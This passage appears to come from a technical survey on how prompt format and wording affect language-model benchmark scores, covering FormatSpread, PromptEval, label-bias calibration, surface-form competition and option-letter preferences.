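Many of the most widely quoted figures on format sensitivity come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper's program, FormatSpread, uses four steps to estimate the spread over a large set of equivalent formats without testing every format on every item.

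1. **Define the equivalent formats.** A grammar divides a template into fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Review", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar can change the separators, the casing of the descriptors, the spacing between fields and the markers of listed options, for example from "(A)" to "[I]". The descriptors keep their words. Further rules exclude unnatural combinations, such as line breaks inside fields that are themselves joined on one line, and any mention of the options in the instruction changes along with their markers.
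2. **Draw a random sample of formats.** The sample comes from the formats equivalent to the dataset's original one.
3. **Search for the best format, then the worst.** Each half of the search receives half the budget of test questions.
4. **Report the interval** from the lowest to the highest accuracy, and the spread between them.

The search treats the choice of format as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The program starts with a probability distribution over each format's accuracy, centred approximately on the accuracy of the original format. In every round, it draws a random value from each distribution, picks the format with the highest value and tests it on a small batch of new items. It then updates that format's distribution with the counts of successes and failures. This method, called Thompson sampling, soon stops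 testing formats that are clearly not the best. To find the worst format, the program starts from the counts already collected and picks the format with the lowest value in each round.

With 320 formats and 51,200 questions, Thompson sampling estimated the spread to within one point of its true value, while dividing the questions equally among the formats gave an error of up to four points. A search that improves a format one small change at a time would probably do badly. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes, one after the other, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracies were in random order.

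The grammar also affects how to read POSIX, because Chatterjee and colleagues based their 20 templates on that grammar. If a template changes the option markers from letters to Roman numerals, a model that chooses the same option has to write "II" instead of "B". This raises the index even though the choice is the same, which may account for some of the large template values on MMLU.

### What FormatSpread found

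For their main test, Sclar and colleagues selected 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and 34 were other classification tasks, each limited to 1,000 items. They sampled ten formats per task and used prompts with one or five solved examples, keeping the choice and order of examples fixed. They mainly used label-probability scoring.

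The median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points. The figure most often repeated is the maximum of 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger samples of formats gave these results:

| Model | Formats | Scoring rule | Median spread | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, one example | 320 | label probability | 17.1 points | 87.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 320 | match at start of answer | 6.4 points | 56.2 points |

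The rows differ in model and scoring rule, so they do not show that GPT-3.5 was less sensitive to format. In the ten-format test, scoring by matching the start of the written answer raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Much of this variation came from answers that named no valid option. For each model, Sclar and colleagues correlated accuracy with the share of answers that named a valid option, right or wrong. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.76 for the two smaller LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for the two Falcon models.

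The scoring rule can determine which format looks better. One task asks the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Under label-probability scoring, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Under string matching, Sclar and colleagues report that the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. The 4.3% score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic bias toward wrong labels. Neither rule used a judge that could interpret freely worded answers, so the experiment does not show how much such a judge would have reduced the spread between formats.

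Changing the prompt format also changed how models ranked. When LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse their order by at least two points. The ranking of formats also varied between models. If one format was worse than another for LLaMA-2-7B, it was also worse for LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Using a single format to compare models can therefore favour one of them.

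These results are few-shot, and Sclar and colleagues describe no zero-shot experiments in the main text or the appendices. The models, from the LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families, date from 2023 or earlier and have long been superseded. The 76-point figure shows that format sensitivity can persist when the prompt includes examples, but it does not measure zero-shot fragility and is little evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

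### How much of a spread is noise

A spread above zero does not by itself show format sensitivity, because accuracy on a limited number of items is an estimate. If a model would classify a share p of all such items correctly, its accuracy on n randomly chosen items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.26 percentage points.

Suppose ten templates are equally good and a researcher tests each on its own random sample of 1,000 items. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten independent, normally distributed values is 3.08 standard deviations, so the researcher would see an average spread of about 3.9 points even with no format sensitivity. With 100 templates, the expected gap is 5.02 standard deviations, or 6.3 points.

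Researchers usually test every template on the same items. An unusually hard sample then lowers all the accuracies together, and they differ only because of items that flip, meaning that one template gets them right and another gets them wrong. If the templates are equally good and every pair has the same flip rate f, the expected spread between the best and worst of ten templates is about 3.08 × √(f / 2n), where n is the number of items. With 1,000 items, the expected spread is 1.4 points at a flip rate of 4% and 3.6 points at 28%.

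A test of whether one template is better than another should take this pairing into account. In both of the following invented cases, template A scores 80% and template B scores 82% on the same 1,000 items:

| Items | Few flips | Many flips |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under both | 790 | 670 |
| Correct only under A | 10 | 130 |
| Correct only under B | 30 | 150 |
| Wrong under both | 170 | 50 |
| Flip rate | 4% | 28% |

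McNemar's test uses only the items that flip, meaning those classified correctly under one template but not the other. If templates A and B are equally good, a flip is as likely to favour A as B. The test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of flips that favour A and c is the number that favour B. When b and c differ by 20, the statistic is 20² / 40 = 10 with 40 flips (p ≈ 0.002) and 20² / 280 = 1.43 with 280 flips (p ≈ 0.23). A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate samples would give p ≈ 0.25 in both cases and fail to detect the clear difference in the first.

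The second case gives weak evidence that B is better on average, but 280 items still changed correctness. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the template caused those changes. If it picks tokens with some randomness, some of the changes may be due to chance, so a researcher should compare them with the flip rate between two runs of the same template.

Testing the best and worst of ten templates on the same items used to pick them would exaggerate the evidence that they differ, because there are 45 possible pairs. One remedy is to pick the two templates using half of the items and test them on the other half.

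Sclar and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the reversals in their model rankings were significant. When they compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, both the original difference and its reversal were significant in 76% of the reversals. Their median spread of 7.5 points is also larger than noise alone would be expected to produce. With ten formats and 1,000 items, independent samples would give a spread of about 4.9 points at 50% accuracy, where noise is greatest. But a spread of three or four points on a single task could be mostly noise.

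### Worst-case and typical templates

The choice of templates also affects the result. A search for the worst of 320 formats shows how badly a model can do with a plausible layout, but a user who writes one ordinary prompt will rarely use that layout. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argued that the measure should depend on the purpose of the test. They proposed the maximum accuracy across templates for a developer who can choose one fixed template, and the average for a company reporting the general performance of a new model. The maximum needs checking on new items because the best template may have scored highest by chance.

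They also proposed a combined score for applications in which both matter:

combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On a task of identifying which word rhymes with another, Falcon-Instruct-7B had a maximum score of 0.74 and an average of 0.17 across templates. Its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. The model would have seemed fairly good at this task with a well-chosen template, but usually poor with one chosen at random.

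Mizrahi and colleagues tested sensitivity to wording by using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase task instructions. People removed the faulty paraphrases, which left an average of 240 per task for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult ones. The main evaluation covered 16 instruction-tuned open models on LMENTRY and only the 11 largest on BIG-bench Hard. Kendall's W, which measures how closely the model rankings agreed across paraphrases, was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. On 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases had a negative Kendall's τ, meaning that more pairs of models changed order than kept it. The higher agreement on BIG-bench Hard is hard to interpret because the tasks and the set of models differed, and its prompts also included an example of the answer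 format.

Some of the most striking results come from very small tests. Mizrahi and colleagues found that replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in "Write a word that excludes the letter" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81%. The accuracies listed for this task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests the test had one item for each letter of the alphabet. A change from 5 to 21 correct answers out of 26 is significant in a paired test, with a p-value of at most about 0.003, but they picked this pair from many as an illustration. In a broader test of all paraphrases together, they found significant differences in performance on 21 of the 25 tasks.

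A benchmark's original instruction may not be typical of the ways it could be phrased. In a smaller test on LMENTRY, four OpenAI models scored higher with the original instruction than their estimated average across paraphrases in 72.5% of cases.

Testing hundreds of templates on every item is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate the whole distribution of accuracies from a small part of the grid. The program selects template-item pairs so that each template and each item receives about the same number of tests. It then fits a model borrowed from educational testing, whose simplest version is

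P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

where θᵢ represents how well template i works and βⱼ represents how difficult item j is. A template tested mostly on hard items therefore gets credit for their difficulty. PromptEval uses the fitted model to predict the untested cells, combines these predictions with the observed results to estimate each template's accuracy, and sorts the estimates. More elaborate versions also use features of the template, such as its punctuation, or a numerical representation of its text.

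The sorted accuracies give quantiles. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile as what a user with no experience of writing prompts might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert might achieve. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates with only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full. Extreme quantiles needed more evaluations than central ones, so the method is better suited to estimating typical performance than spread. PromptEval's simplest model assumes that a better template raises the chance of success on every item, so it cannot represent a template that helps with one group of items and harms another. The flip rate also cannot be calculated from an estimated accuracy distribution.

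Maia Polo and colleagues also collected full results for 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates. When scores were averaged over the benchmark's 57 subjects, the spreads were relatively small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Most models had an average spread of around 10 points within single subjects. But a subject has only about 250 items on average. For a subject of that size, with 100 equally good templates and a flip rate of 10%, the formula above gives an expected spread of about 7 points when its multiplier is changed to 5.02. Much of the variation within subjects may therefore be noise, and some of it may be real effects that cancel out across subjects.

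Researchers can apply the same approach to the instructions given to a model that judges other models' answers. Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge four models using 100 versions of its instructions, and kept the prompts those models had answered the same. The models' ranking changed under 36% of the versions.

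## Why leaving out examples can magnify sensitivity

Solved examples indicate the task, the permitted answers and the kind of text to expect, as well as what form the answer should take and where it should go. Without them, the template has to supply all of this information. One template may supply most of it and another almost none, so changing the template can also change how well the prompt defines the task. Accuracy may then vary more across templates than it would with examples.

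### What the examples supply

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) changed one part of the examples at a time to find out which parts improve performance. They tested six language models, from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They scored each model in two ways. The direct method compares the probabilities of the labels given the text, as in label-probability scoring. The channel method compares the probabilities of the text given each label.

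| Change to the examples | What the change takes away | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the permitted labels | the match between text and label | average loss of 2.6 points in classification, 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks |
| Random sentences from another source as texts | the kind of input | loss of 3 to 16 points in three of four combinations of model and method |
| Random English words as labels | the permitted answers | loss of 5 to 16 points with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
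| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | the pairing of text and label | about as bad as no examples, or worse |

The channel method gives the model the label and scores the text, so the model does not need to infer which words count as labels. This may be why hiding the permitted answers did so little harm under that method. The zero-shot tests discussed so far use either the direct method or the model's written answer, and the permitted answers matter in both cases.

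The correct labels contributed surprisingly little, but this result needs some qualification. In a two-class task, random labels are right about half the time. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification, although it still did better than with no examples. Even random labels lowered its score by nearly 14 points on a set of sentences from financial news. Several models were also hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets under the direct method, so random labels could not make them much worse. In a later version of the paper, Min and colleagues acknowledged a finding by Kim and colleagues (2022) that reversing the labels substantially lowers classification performance.

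Much of the benefit of examples came from information that a template could state in words. Four examples gave a large gain, and using more than eight added little. Min and colleagues suggested that instructions play largely the same role as examples, because both help a model use an ability it already has. They also concluded that zero-shot accuracy may understate a model's ability to do a task without examples.

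### Underspecified prompts compared with instructions

Pecher and colleagues tested how much a more informative template helps when there are no examples. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-2-13B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on SST-2, AG News and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. For each dataset, they wrote or collected ten underspecified templates and ten instruction templates, which state the task and the permitted answers. They used GPT-4o to generate more templates when they could not find ten that were different enough. The models always output the most probable next token, so none of the variation came from random sampling.

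The table gives some of the mean accuracies under label-probability scoring, with the standard deviation across the ten templates in brackets.

| Dataset and model | Underspecified templates | Instruction templates |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B base | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B instruction-tuned | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-13B base | 37.6% (12.3) | 41.6% (2.2) |
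| MMLU, LLaMA-2-13B instruction-tuned | 45.6% (15.2) | 55.6% (0.8) |
| SST-2, LLaMA-3.2-3B base | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B base | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B instruction-tuned | 61.6% (3.8) | 70.4% (1.3) |

On MMLU, the instruction templates almost eliminated the variation. With the underspecified templates, the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B varied even more than the base version, so instruction tuning was not enough by itself.

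Most of the variation seems to come from a few templates. Pecher and colleagues divided the templates into those that gave the label words above-average probability and those that gave them below-average probability. With the underspecified MMLU templates, base LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 52.7% in the first group and 22.4% in the second, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. These figures match the overall mean and standard deviation if the first group contains seven templates and the second three. In that case, the difference between the groups accounts for about 93% of the variance across all ten.

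Three of the ten underspecified MMLU templates end with the question and a line break. The other seven end in words that lead into an answer, such as "Answer:" or "The best answer seems to be". The three templates that led to guessing may well be the ones with no lead-in. If so, the standard deviation of 14.4 points mostly shows that the model needs some indication of where the answer goes, and is weak evidence of how the model responds to small changes in a usable prompt.

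A related weakness of the comparison is that the two sets of templates end differently. All ten instruction templates for MMLU end in "Answer:", and all ten for SST-2 end in "Sentiment:". The underspecified templates for SST-2 end in various unfinished sentences, including "my emotional stance is" and "my feedback to the film is". The instruction templates are therefore more alike just before the model answers, which would reduce the variation even if the instructions had no effect. Pecher and colleagues could have separated the effect of the instructions from that of the endings by giving both sets the same endings.

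Instructions also made some results worse. On SST-2, they lowered the mean accuracy of base LLaMA-3.2-3B by five points and more than doubled its standard deviation. On AG News, they lowered the accuracy of all three base models. Base LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 65.9% there even with the underspecified templates that had low label probabilities, slightly above its 65.7% with the instruction templates that had high label probabilities. Pecher and colleagues suggest that the dataset or the models may be the cause. The instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-2-13B gained nine points from the same instructions that lowered the base version's accuracy by eleven, so base models may make poor use of instructions.

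### Very small label probabilities

Under the underspecified templates, the models often gave the label words almost no probability. The table shows averages for base LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Label word | Underspecified templates | Instruction templates |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: negative | 0.006 | 0.228 |
| SST-2: positive | 0.019 | 0.298 |
| AG News: world | 0.00005 | 0.112 |
| AG News: sports | 0.00025 | 0.077 |
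| AG News: business | 0.00016 | 0.103 |
| AG News: science and technology | 0.00009 | 0.033 |

Pecher and colleagues argue that choosing between such small label probabilities is close to choosing at random, and that this contributes to prompt sensitivity. As evidence, they report that among templates of the same kind on the same dataset, those with higher label probabilities always had higher average accuracy. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, 0.53 for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.34 for LLaMA-2-13B.

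Very small label probabilities can still carry information about the item. A ratio of two to one favours the same class whether the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 or 0.00004 and 0.00002. On AG News, base LLaMA-3.1-8B scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, although its four label words together had less than a thousandth of the probability. The instructions raised these probabilities by a factor of several hundred or more, but accuracy fell. Small label probabilities may still make the ratio more sensitive to irrelevant details of the template.

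### What the probes found

Pecher and colleagues also looked for where in the model underspecification causes problems. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct class from the activations. They used as many labelled training items as there were test items, then measured the probe's accuracy on the test items.

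In the middle layers, the probes were quite accurate with both kinds of template. Instructions usually helped only slightly, although they helped considerably more for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU. Accuracy peaked around layer 20, then fell close to chance in the last layers. For LLaMA-2-13B, it dropped much earlier and stayed around chance on MMLU. Pecher and colleagues concluded that underspecified prompts barely affect the model's internal representation of the item and mainly disrupt the last layers, where the model prepares its output.

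This would explain how a model can fail under one template and succeed under another even if it processes the review the same way. But a probe learns the task and the permitted classes from its labelled training items, and the underspecified prompt leaves this information out. The probe's success shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the classes, but it doesn't show that the model would use that information to answer.

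The fall in the last layers is also hard to interpret. A model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's activations, and base LLaMA-3.1-8B scored far above chance on AG News using those probabilities. The last layer must therefore still have contained the information, even if the probe could not extract it. This makes the results from the middle layers better evidence for Pecher and colleagues' conclusion than the later decline.

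### How label bias lowers accuracy

A template can also reduce accuracy by making one label word more probable for every item. In an invented example, a researcher calculates the log-odds of "positive" for each review x under template T:

s(x) = ln( P("positive" | T(x)) / P("negative" | T(x)) )

Label-probability scoring chooses "positive" when the log-odds s is above zero. Suppose half of the reviews are positive and half are negative, and that s is normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. The model then classifies Φ(1), or 84.1%, of each class correctly, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

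Now the researcher switches to a template that adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "positive" for every review, perhaps because the template's last words often precede that word in ordinary text. The model classifies Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, of the positive reviews correctly, but only Φ(−0.5), or 30.9%, of the negative ones. Overall accuracy falls to 65.1%. About 34% of the predictions change, all from negative to positive.

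The reviews have the same order by log-odds under both templates. Subtracting 1.5 from every score, or moving the boundary from 0 to 1.5, restores accuracy to 84.1%. The model separates positive from negative reviews equally well under both templates, even though the 19-point spread in accuracy between them would look like serious fragility.

The same shift does less harm when the model separates the classes more clearly. If the means are +d and −d and the template adds b, then

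accuracy = ½ × [Φ(d + b) + Φ(d − b)]

| Distance of each mean from zero (d) | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift of 1.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 65.1% | 19.0 points |
| 2 | 97.7% | 84.6% | 13.1 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 96.7% | 3.2 points |

Examples could therefore reduce sensitivity by making the shift more similar across templates, or by moving the reviews further from the boundary so that the same shift changes fewer answers.

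In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found shifts of this kind in GPT-3. With one sentiment prompt, the model gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews as well as positive ones. Raising the probability required to classify a review as positive from 50% to 68% would have produced 94% accuracy.

"Calibrate Before Use" reports that GPT-3 is biased towards labels that are frequent among the examples, labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. The first two biases mostly come from the examples, so a zero-shot test largely avoids them, but the third affects zero-shot tests too. On DBPedia, a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" without examples. How often it predicted a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the label word is on the web.

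Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found some evidence that templates strongly affect a model's scores in general. They tested 11 models with at most four billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 items from each dataset. They divided the variation in the next token's logit, the score from which a model computes that token's probability, into a part due to the template and a part due to the question. The template accounted for more of the variation than the question did in nine of the 11 models. This result does not measure label bias, because a template that raises the logits of all label words equally doesn't change any answers.

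Liu and Chu also derived an approximate limit on how far two prompts with the same meaning can differ in the log-probability of a given next token:

| ln P(y | h₁) − ln P(y | h₀) | ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Here h₀ and h₁ are the model's internal representations of the two prompts, and g is the gradient, which measures how quickly the log-probability of the token y changes as the representation changes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the representations grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last, so the limit became too loose to keep the two log-probabilities close. A loose limit allows a large difference without causing one, and the approximation behind the formula is reliable only when the distance is small. The analysis applies to prompts with or without examples, so it does not explain why leaving out examples would increase sensitivity.

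### Contextual calibration

In practice, a researcher does not know how much a template shifts the log-odds. Zhao and colleagues proposed estimating the shift by inserting a text with no content, such as "N/A", into the template. An unbiased model should give every class the same probability for this input, so any difference measures label bias.

Let p be the list of label probabilities for an item, rescaled to add up to one, and let p_cf be the corresponding list for the content-free input. The general form of the correction is

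q = softmax(Wp + b)

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Contextual calibration sets b to zero and uses W to divide each label probability by its content-free value. It therefore chooses the class c with the highest ratio

p(c) / p_cf(c)

With a prompt containing two examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the input was "N/A". After calibration, a review counts as positive only if GPT-3 gives "Positive" a probability above 61.8%. In the invented example above, the biased template would give an ideal neutral text log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of about 82% for "positive". Dividing each label's probability by its probability for the neutral text subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of every review.

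Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for three content-free inputs: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. Their results for the largest version of GPT-3 suggest that label bias explains much of the poor zero-shot accuracy on some datasets and little of it on others:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, calibrated | One example, not calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 79.3% |
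| AG News (4 topics) | 43.9% | 73.9% | 62.1% |
| TREC (6 question types) | 47.4% | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 71.6% | 75.8% | 93.3% |
| RTE (2 classes) | 57.8% | 57.8% | 62.9% |

On AG News, calibration raised zero-shot accuracy by 30 points, more than adding an example did. On SST-2, adding an example raised accuracy by 22 points, while calibration raised it by only four, so most of the example's benefit must have come from something other than correcting a constant bias.

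These figures come from one template per dataset, so they show that accuracy rose but don't show whether sensitivity fell. Zhao and colleagues tested sensitivity separately, with 15 templates for SST-2 and a fixed set of examples. Calibration raised the mean accuracy and reduced the variation between templates.

Pecher and colleagues' experiments include calibration without examples, using an empty string as the content-free input. The results were mixed:

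| Dataset, model and templates | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, LLaMA-3.2-3B base, instruction | 77.6% (11.9) | 78.3% (7.0) |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.1-8B instruction-tuned, underspecified | 51.2% (20.7) | 52.0% (19.9) |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-13B base, underspecified | 37.6% (12.3) | 38.5% (11.6) |
| AG News, LLaMA-3.1-8B base, instruction | 62.9% (5.0) | 54.9% (4.6) |
| AG News, LLaMA-2-13B base, underspecified | 60.5% (7.6) | 45.9% (7.9) |

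On SST-2, calibration removed a good part of the variation, as it should if the templates mainly shift the log-odds. It made almost no difference on MMLU, where instructions had nearly eliminated the variation. If the empty string correctly measures a constant preference for some letters, that preference cannot be the main reason the underspecified MMLU templates differed so much. The missing lead-in to the answer is a more likely cause. On AG News, calibration did considerable harm.

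Calibration can do harm partly because no content-free input is certain to be neutral. Zhao and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on AG News at 48.5% without calibration, 57.3% with "abc" as the content-free input and 64.5% with "N/A". *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a systematic failure on tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If a researcher enters "N/A" for both texts, they are identical, and the model tends to label them a match. Calibration then treats this reasonable response as label bias and corrects for a preference that the model does not have.

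Contextual calibration also applies the same correction to every item under a template. It cannot help if a template shifts short reviews one way and long reviews another, or if the template leaves the model unable to separate the classes. Like label-probability scoring, it requires access to the model's probabilities.

### When different wordings compete

Label bias comes partly from how common each label word is. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with answers that can be worded in several ways. A model divides its probability among all possible texts, including ones not on the researcher's list. When asked for the most populous country in North America, GPT-3 may give high probabilities to "USA" and "United States". But if the only options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", it gives "Canada" the higher probability, because hardly anyone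 writes "U.S. of A.".

In the zero-shot tests that Holtzman and colleagues studied, the prompt contained the question but not the answer options, which the researcher used only when calculating their probabilities. Unlike someone taking a multiple-choice test, the model had no indication of which wordings were permitted. Examples can show the permitted wordings when the label words are always the same, but they are less useful when every question has its own options.

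Holtzman and colleagues' correction compares the probability of an answer y after the full question x with its probability after a short text x_domain that indicates only the type of question:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain)

Domain conditional pointwise mutual information measures how much a question raises the probability of an answer. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after the full question to its probability after a short text. For "The bar closed because", the short text is "because". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "it was 3am" has a probability of 0.0002 after the full sentence and 0.000002 after "because", while "it was crowded" has probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.00002. "It was crowded" is more probable after the full sentence, but that is only 20 times its probability after "because", compared with 100 times for "it was 3am", so the correction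 selects "it was 3am".

For fixed label words, Holtzman and colleagues' method is almost the same calculation as contextual calibration. Both divide a label's probability by its probability in a prompt without the item. For that prompt, contextual calibration uses the whole template with an empty or meaningless item, while Holtzman and colleagues use a few closing words. Their method can also handle options that change from question to question.

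With the largest version of GPT-3, the correction raised zero-shot accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.2% to 58.0%, compared with 43.8% for length normalisation. Holtzman and colleagues report that the correction did better than the other rules on most datasets and with different prompts. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length normalisation raised it to 77.2%. The correction also lowered accuracy on the easier part of the ARC science questions, from 73.5% to 63.3%.

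Holtzman and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings caused the errors by using COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, and calculating the probability of the premise after each answer. The scored text was the same for every option, so no option could lose because of rare wording. All of the scoring rules then performed well.

The correction removes the effect of how rare an answer is in questions of that type, but it does not add up the probabilities of all the ways to express the same answer. A synonym that is common only after one particular question can still take probability from the listed option, and the short reference text will not show this. The researcher also has to choose the wording of the reference text, which is another choice that may affect the score.

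### Preferences for option letters

Listing the options in the prompt and marking them with letters avoids competition between wordings, because the model only has to choose a letter. But models also prefer some letters to others. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models, mainly without examples. They rearranged the options in MMLU so that the correct answer always had the same letter. The table shows the effect on zero-shot accuracy:

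| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA-30B's accuracy rises from well below GPT-3.5-Turbo's to slightly above it when the correct answer is always A. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

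A model that often chooses A may be biased toward the letter or toward whichever option comes first. Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across questions grouped by correct letter. On MMLU, the bias was 5.5 points. It was 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be marked C, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out the chosen option. This suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias was mostly toward letters rather than positions.

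The results for other models were less consistent. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias without the letters, and the bias of two LLaMA-2 models increased slightly on MMLU and ARC. Removing the letters also lowered accuracy in most cases and, for the open models, required comparing the probabilities of whole options, which brings back the problem of competing wordings.

Changing the option markers altered the bias more than the overall accuracy. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, the bias was 3.8 points for options marked 1 to 4 and 8.1 for letters in brackets, while accuracy stayed between 65.8% and 67.2%. A preference for one letter helps on questions where that letter is correct and hurts on the others, so the effects can largely cancel out in a balanced test. Telling the model that the options were in random order and to consider them without bias did not reduce the bias.

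Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, which treats the probability of a letter as the product of a preference for the letter and a preference for the option's content:

P(letter i | question, order) ∝ P_prior(letter i) × P_content(option marked i)

To estimate the letter preference, a researcher rotates the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, so that every option appears once with every letter. In an invented question with two options, the model gives A odds of 4 to 1 when A marks option X and 1.5 to 1 when A marks option Y, so it chooses A both times. The geometric mean of the two odds, √(4 × 1.5) ≈ 2.45, is the preference for the letter A. Dividing 4 by 2.45 leaves odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of option X, whichever letter marks it.

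PriDe then applies the average letter preference to the remaining questions. It doesn't need correct answers or content-free inputs. The estimate combines letter and position preferences because each letter normally has a fixed position. The method assumes that option order does not affect the model's preference for each option's content, so it cannot correct a model that overlooks a long option whenever it comes last.

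These measurements may overstate how much a preference for certain letters affects users. Zheng and colleagues compared letter probabilities for the open models and read only the first token that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that earlier studies of this bias evaluated only the first token, and compares the robustness of first-token scores with that of the full answers instruction-tuned models write. It concludes that these models are, in the words of its subtitle, "More Robust Multiple Choice Selectors than You Think".

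In Zheng and colleagues' tests, adding five examples often reduced the models' preference for certain answer letters but sometimes changed its direction. LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely without examples and too often with them. Adding examples to stabilise a multiple-choice test may therefore replace one label bias with another.

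## How zero-shot tests can hide sensitivity

A zero-shot test can also make a model look less sensitive to its prompt than it is. Accuracy may stay the same across templates because the model gives every item the same class, or because a new template corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. A prompt without examples has fewer parts that could vary, and a model may be stable only under templates that resemble its training data.

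### Constant answers

Two of Pecher and colleagues' scores on SST-2 stayed the same under all ten templates, apparently because each model gave every sentence the same class. Base LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 50.92% when the researchers added a series of placeholder tokens for unknown words to each prompt, a technique meant to reduce sensitivity. The instruction-tuned LLaMA-2-13B scored 49.08% with chat tags, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply.

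*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) lists the majority-class level for SST-2 as 50.9%, which fits this explanation. The average label probabilities also fit it. With the placeholder tokens, LLaMA-3.2-3B gave "positive" a higher probability than "negative" (0.00126 and 0.00026 under the underspecified templates), while LLaMA-2-13B gave "negative" a slightly higher one (0.01015 and 0.00992).

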